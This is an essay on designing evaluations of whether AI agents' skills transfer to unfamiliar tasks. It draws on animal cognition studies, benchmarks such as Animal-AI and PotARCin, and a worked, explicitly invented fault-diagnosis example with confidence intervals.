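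An agent's failure can also have more than one explanation. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a test in which an experimenter put a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the treat there. Dogs often failed to find the treat, seemingly because they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that they do have this ability. Evaluators should list possible obstacles of this kind before they test an agent, because it is easy to think of an excuse for any failure afterwards.

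### Tasks at increasing distance from practice

The evaluator can then build four sets of tasks:

- **Same task:** new examples of what the agent has practised.
- **Changed surface:** the same problems with different names, wording or layout.
- **Changed structure:** problems in the same subject that the practised procedure does not solve.
- **New domain:** problems in another subject that require the same ability.

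*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) varies only a surface feature of the task, the network addresses. Agents learn to attack five versions of a simulated company network, then face a sixth with new addresses. The researchers also test them on a version they have practised on. An agent that fails there has not learned the task, so its failure on the sixth version would not be a failure of transfer.

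Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, measured transfer over a range of distances. They trained copies of a small language model on 64 programming problems, some by imitating worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning. They compared copies that had learned those problems about equally well.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
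|---|---|---|---|
| Practised problem | 26% | 69% | 71% |
| Same problem, different programming language | 24% | 44% | 63% |
| Same problem, different story | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Different problem, same technique | 24% | 18% | 32% |
| Unrelated recent problem | 22% | 20% | 34% |

The two methods would have looked equal if tested only on the practised problems. On problems with a new story, the imitating copy did no better than before training, but the other copy had gained 14 percentage points. The comparison with the untrained model matters because the more distant problems were also harder on average. All the tests were in programming, so they do not show whether either method helps in a new domain.

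Another approach is to test whether a model can use the same knowledge in different ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) extends the ARC puzzles by asking a model to write a program for each puzzle's rule, judge whether five examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. The five models tested passed all of these tasks on 21–58% of puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores.

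Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 88% chance of passing each of five tests would pass all five 53% of the time. Models also often contradicted a rule after writing a correct program for it, which is better evidence of a gap in understanding.

### Repeated attempts, harnesses and errors

A single run can make an agent's results look more stable than they are. GPT-5.4 passed all five of the *PotARCin* tests on 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Evaluators should run each task more than once and record which tasks the agent solves as well as how many.

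First-try success also does not show how fast an agent learns. An evaluator can measure this by giving the agent a series of unfamiliar tasks, with feedback and a record of its earlier attempts. A second copy of the agent should attempt the same series without feedback. If both copies improve equally, the later tasks were probably easier.

The evaluator should repeat the tests with at least two harnesses, because changing the harness alone has moved scores on ARC-AGI-3 by tens of percentage points. Each harness should stay the same at every distance and contain no advice about the test tasks. Meertens and colleagues note that tests of individual drones reveal little about what a swarm can do. Similarly, an evaluator testing a team of AI agents has to decide whether the claim is about one agent or the team.

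An agent's errors deserve as much attention as its scores, because rival mechanisms often fail in different ways, as the misplaced searches of desert ants showed. Researchers with access to a model's internal signals can also alter the signal thought to underlie the ability and see whether behaviour changes, as with the taxi model's position signal.

### An invented example

Suppose a company trains an agent on simulated office networks, each with one fault, and claims that it can find the cause of a fault in an unfamiliar system. If the agent relies on familiar machine names and error messages, it should fail when these are changed. If it follows a checklist that works only for single faults, it should cope with the changed names and messages but fail when two faults interact. If it can reason from test results to causes, it should keep most of its success in both cases, and some of it in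 a new domain.

The evaluator writes a set of 40 tasks for each distance. Forty network technicians each attempt one task from each set, and the agent attempts all the tasks. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Tasks | People: solved (95% interval) | People: share retained | Agent: solved (95% interval) | Agent: share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task: one fault, office network | 34 of 40 (71–93%) | 100% | 36 of 40 (77–96%) | 100% |
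| Changed surface: machines renamed | 33 of 40 (68–91%) | 97% | 34 of 40 (71–93%) | 94% |
| Changed structure: two interacting faults | 28 of 40 (55–82%) | 82% | 14 of 40 (22–50%) | 39% |
| New domain: water-supply system | 22 of 40 (40–69%) | 65% | 10 of 40 (14–40%) | 28% |

The share retained is the number solved divided by the number solved in the first row. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which Beger and colleagues also use. For a success rate p on n tasks, with z = 1.96, the limits are:

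(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 successes in 40 tasks, this gives (0.398 ± 0.155)/1.096, or 22% to 50%.

The agent does almost as well with the new names, so it is not just recognising familiar ones. Its sharp drop in performance on interacting faults fits the checklist explanation. The technicians also do worse on those tasks, which suggests the tasks are harder, but their drop is much smaller. The evaluator might conclude that the agent has a narrow skill at finding single faults.

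The agent may instead have failed because it lost its earlier results. In 19 of the 26 failures on interacting faults, it repeated tests it had already run. The harness deletes the oldest results after 30 steps, and finding two faults usually takes longer than that. To check this explanation, the evaluator repeats the evaluation on new tasks with a harness that keeps a complete log but offers no advice.

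| Tasks | Agent with a complete log: solved (95% interval) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 38 of 40 (83–99%) | 100% |
| Changed surface | 37 of 40 (80–97%) | 97% |
| Changed structure | 33 of 40 (68–91%) | 87% |
| New domain | 16 of 40 (26–55%) | 42% |

The agent now does at least as well as the technicians on interacting faults, so the evaluator has to drop the checklist explanation. The earlier result was accurate for the agent with its old harness, but it understated what the model could do.

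The agent solved 16 water-supply tasks and the technicians solved 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evaluator would need about 170 tasks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. The company's claim about unfamiliar systems therefore remains unproven, although the agent's skill clearly extends beyond single faults.

A test of learning could have the agent and each technician practise on ten water-supply tasks with feedback, then attempt 40 new ones. If the agent now solves 31 and the technicians 32, the agent probably lacked knowledge of water systems and could acquire it about as quickly as people. If it still solves only 16, its method of diagnosis may be specific to computer networks.

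The share retained can mislead if an evaluator reports it alone. If more training had raised the agent's score on familiar tasks from 36 to 40, the share it retained in the new domain would have fallen from 28% to 25%, even though it handled water systems just as well as before.

### Animal-AI

Animal-AI is a large set of tests for AI agents based on animal experiments. An agent collects balls for reward in a simulated three-dimensional arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. The tests cover skills such as getting round obstacles, keeping track of hidden objects and using tools. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Alhas et al., 2023) describes the results of a 2019 competition that used 300 tasks, each in three variants. The organisers kept the tasks secret until entrants had finished training their agents, so success required some transfer from the training tasks the entrants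 had chosen.

Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 later played 40 of the tasks and did significantly better overall than the best agents. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* notes that neither the children nor the agents had practised these problems extensively. The two leading agents did better than the children on simple food-fetching tasks and about as well at choosing between rewards. Both children and agents found the tests of causal reasoning, memory for hidden objects and number difficult, so low scores on them are not a weakness specific to AI.

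The researchers also tested a hand-written program that detected objects ahead and moved towards rewards. It did well at fetching food and on a set of tasks called Internal Modelling, so agents can apparently pass many of the Internal Modelling tasks without much of an internal model. This would have been hard to notice without the comparison to a simple program.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the children's 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models solved some of the easiest tasks but few of the others, and the children did much better. Mecattaf and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the children's common sense about physical objects.

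The controls are another possible explanation. A model had to write short scripts, such as an instruction to turn 180 degrees, and saw one picture after each script finished, so it could turn past a ball without seeing it. Models often headed for a ball and narrowly missed. They could also use only 30 scripts per task, whereas the children could adjust their movements continuously. The children could learn from one arena to the next, but the models started afresh each time.

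The researchers acknowledge all these obstacles but did not measure their effects. They propose first training models on simple navigation, which would make steering easier without teaching the models to solve the harder tests. The three models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how well current models perform.

### Matching a model's output by other means

Evaluators can test whether a result requires some ability by building a system without that ability and seeing if it gets the same result. MaBouDi and colleagues did this for honeybees' apparent grasp of number with their model of nine simulated neurons. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its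 developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

The LAPITHS team used an experiment in which a player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes goes to the other planet. The player then picks one of two aliens, and the chosen alien may hand over treasure. The team gave general-purpose language models information about the rewards and measured how well they predicted people's choices. The error was the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice.

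| Predictor | Error | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Best general-purpose model | 0.54 | 58% |
| Standard psychological model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |

The general-purpose model came close without any training on human decisions of this kind. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that predicting people's choices is not evidence of thinking as people do. The general point is sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The supposedly non-cognitive systems it tested are large language models, much like Centaur, and a simple program with the same score would have been more convincing. The models also received information about the rewards available in the current round, which a player learns only after choosing. When the researchers withheld this information, the errors of the two models they retested rose to 0.67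 and 0.69, almost as bad as tossing a coin.

LAPITHS also scores a system on whether its mechanisms match those in theories of human thinking. Centaur met one of the four requirements for this match and scored 0.42 out of 1 overall. This is a reasonable way to judge whether Centaur explains human decisions, but a poor test of whether an agent can make good decisions, since the agent might use a method no human uses.

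### Unknown training data, unequal practice and published tests

One objection to this procedure is that nobody outside the company that trained a model knows how far a test is from the model's training data. The data are secret, and so broad that they may include something similar to almost any task. Success on a seemingly distant task is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may have practised it.

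Hidden practice is less of a problem when a model fails. Practice should help the model, so if its score still drops sharply, unfamiliarity with the material probably doesn't explain the drop. The *PotARCin* puzzles were public, and developers had reportedly trained two of the models, or a predecessor, on them. The models still did much worse when they had to use the rules in other ways. Researchers can also avoid the problem by adding the practice themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 64 programming problems. They then know exactly what the extra training contained, though not what the model had learned before.

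Human controls may also have had more relevant practice than the agent. A child who plays Animal-AI has spent years handling real objects, and some of the technicians in the invented example may have repaired their own plumbing. No human group will have had the same experience as a model, but an evaluator can recruit groups with different backgrounds, such as technicians, plumbers and people with neither kind of training, to see how much experience matters. The human results also show whether people can solve the tasks and which sets are harder, but they cannot establish on their own which system is more general.

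Researchers can train agents on any published test. After the Animal-AI competition, the organisers released the tasks, and researchers trained two standard learning programs on one variant of each task. One program would have finished 25th in the original competition and the other 61st out of 64, slightly below an agent that moved at random. Training on a published test does not guarantee success, but the resulting scores no longer measure transfer to unseen tasks.

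Evaluators can publish their methods and a few examples while keeping the scored tasks secret. They also need to change the structure of the tasks from time to time, because developers can train a model on thousands of invented tasks in a known format. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new puzzles for *PotARCin*, and models passed all five tests on only 1–8% of them. They have since released the puzzles, so a higher score could now reflect either better reasoning or practice. Good transfer tests may lose most of their value after a few uses, so evaluators need to keep replacing them.

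### Choosing evidence for a decision

An agent can be dangerous without general ability. If it can break into one common type of computer system, it may do great harm even if it fails when someone changes the system's structure. Poor transfer is little reassurance, because an attacker can choose a target that suits the agent or train the agent on a copy of the target. Tests for hazards should therefore measure the dangerous skill itself, with realistic targets and the strongest harness available.

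Before claiming that a model cannot do something, evaluators should make a serious attempt to get it to succeed. They should try several harnesses, useful tools, worked examples, many attempts and, if possible, extra training, and report what they tried. They should also read the failed runs to look for scoring errors and obstacles such as Animal-AI's clumsy controls.

Even a complete absence of successes proves less than it seems to. If a model fails all 40 tasks, its true success rate could still be about 7%. An attacker who could make 50 independent attempts at that rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once:

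1 − 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 0.97

Claiming that an agent will cope in new settings requires evidence that its skill transfers to settings like those. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained tool-using agents got worse to varying degrees when users' requests, the available tools, the results they received or the subject changed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a direct check for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. Evaluators rank the agents on all but one group of tasks, then see whether the ranking holds for the group they left out. A company that wants an agent for hydraulic pumps would know whether results on chillers are a useful guide.

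Average scores can hide changes that matter to users. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) points out that when an evaluator rewords a set of tasks, new failures on some can cancel out new successes on others. An agent might solve 80 of 100 requests both before and after rewording, yet fail at 15 it solved before. Evaluators should therefore compare results task by task before recommending an agent for work where people will phrase the same request in many ways.

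Some uses require no transfer. If an agent will only ever process one company's invoices in one format, its success rate on a representative sample of those invoices is the right evidence. The company still needs a way to notice when the format changes.
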